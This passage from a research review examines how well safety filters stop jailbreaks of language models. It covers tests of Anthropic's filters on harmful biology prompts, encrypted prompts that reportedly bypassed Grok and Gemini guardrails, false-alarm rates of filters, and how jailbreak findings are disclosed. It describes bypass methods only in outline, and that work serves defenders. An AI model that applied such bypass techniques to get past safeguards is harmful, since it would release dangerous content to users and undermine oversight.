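The results above come from open models and research prototypes, but Zhu and colleagues tested the filters that Anthropic uses on its own products, which examine the model's answer together with the request. They applied each of their 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts, collected answers from three Claude models and recorded how often the filters failed to block the exchange. For most of the jailbreaks, the failure rate was close to zero.

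The Anthropic filter did much better than the open filters did in Zhang and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that an attacker has to get both the request and the answer past it. It also covers a narrow subject, whereas the open filters had to recognize every kind of harm in a general benchmark. But most of the jailbreaks came from people who had reported them to Anthropic or tested its systems for the company, so Anthropic could have strengthened the filter against them. With 25 prompts, even a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The comparison also measured only missed attacks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate biology questions the filter blocks.

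A stronger automated attack still succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) provides further evidence that a filter and a model can interpret the same input differently.

### False alarms and delay

Filters, like judges, produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an encoded attack, and a filter correctly classifies 99.5% of attacks and 99.5% of other prompts, only about 2% of the prompts it flags would be attacks.

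Some users would also get more false alarms than others. An office worker who writes in English would rarely set off the filter, while a programmer, a speaker of a rare language or a chemist pasting in long formulas might do so every day. An average false-alarm rate measured on English prompts does not show this difference.

A threshold that works for one set of users may not work for another either. An older kind of filter flags text with high perplexity, which is text to which a language model assigns low probability. Jain and colleagues found that such a filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues used a perplexity threshold meant to keep false alarms within 1%, but in their own test it flagged 26.75% of harmless prompts.

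False alarms do less damage if the system doesn't refuse every flagged prompt. Jain and colleagues suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences, so that a false alarm delays the user's answer instead of blocking it. This also means that slow defences run only on flagged prompts. Zhang and colleagues' decoding step made the system take 1.9 times as long as it did with the filter alone, because the target model had to process each request more than once. Measuring characters per token or running a probe adds almost no time, so these methods are better suited to checking every prompt.

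### What researchers publish and withhold

A researcher who finds a bug in ordinary software usually reports it privately and publishes the details after the developer has released a fix. This is harder with jailbreaks because companies may not accept reports of them. Anthropic pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and many of those in Zhu and colleagues' study came from that programme, but Google's disclosure programme excludes them. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Adversa AI told xAI about the encrypted prompts in June 2026, tried again twice in August and received no response. Adversa AI then published its findings with advice for defenders. By that time the method worked less often on Google's model, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or both.

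Goel and colleagues argue for publishing their techniques because model developers need the information to improve their systems, and because the techniques are fairly simple and similar to ones already published, so a determined attacker could develop them independently. However, they share the finished templates only with verified researchers. Publishing the techniques but restricting the templates makes sense because most of an attacker's work is finding templates that succeed. TurboFuzzLLM's templates worked on nearly all new requests without further fuzzing, so anyone who obtained them could skip that work.

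Zhu and colleagues likewise left out their full templates and gave only a short description of each jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues released code for attacks that were already public or closely based on published ones, but they did not release attack images, decoded requests or model answers.

Withholding material makes the results harder to check. Souly and colleagues found that a published jailbreak was much less effective than reported, which they could discover only because they were able to try reproducing it. Outsiders can't repeat Zhu and colleagues' test of Anthropic's filters without the templates, and Anthropic both built the filters and ran the test. Giving an independent institute access to the full set would let it check the results without making the jailbreaks public.

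Some useful data carries little of this risk. Zychlinski and Kainan published all of their roughly 120,000 prompts, which are mostly ordinary questions and instructions in plain and encoded form. Filter developers can use such a collection to measure how often their filters block harmless encoded text, a test Yang and colleagues left for later.
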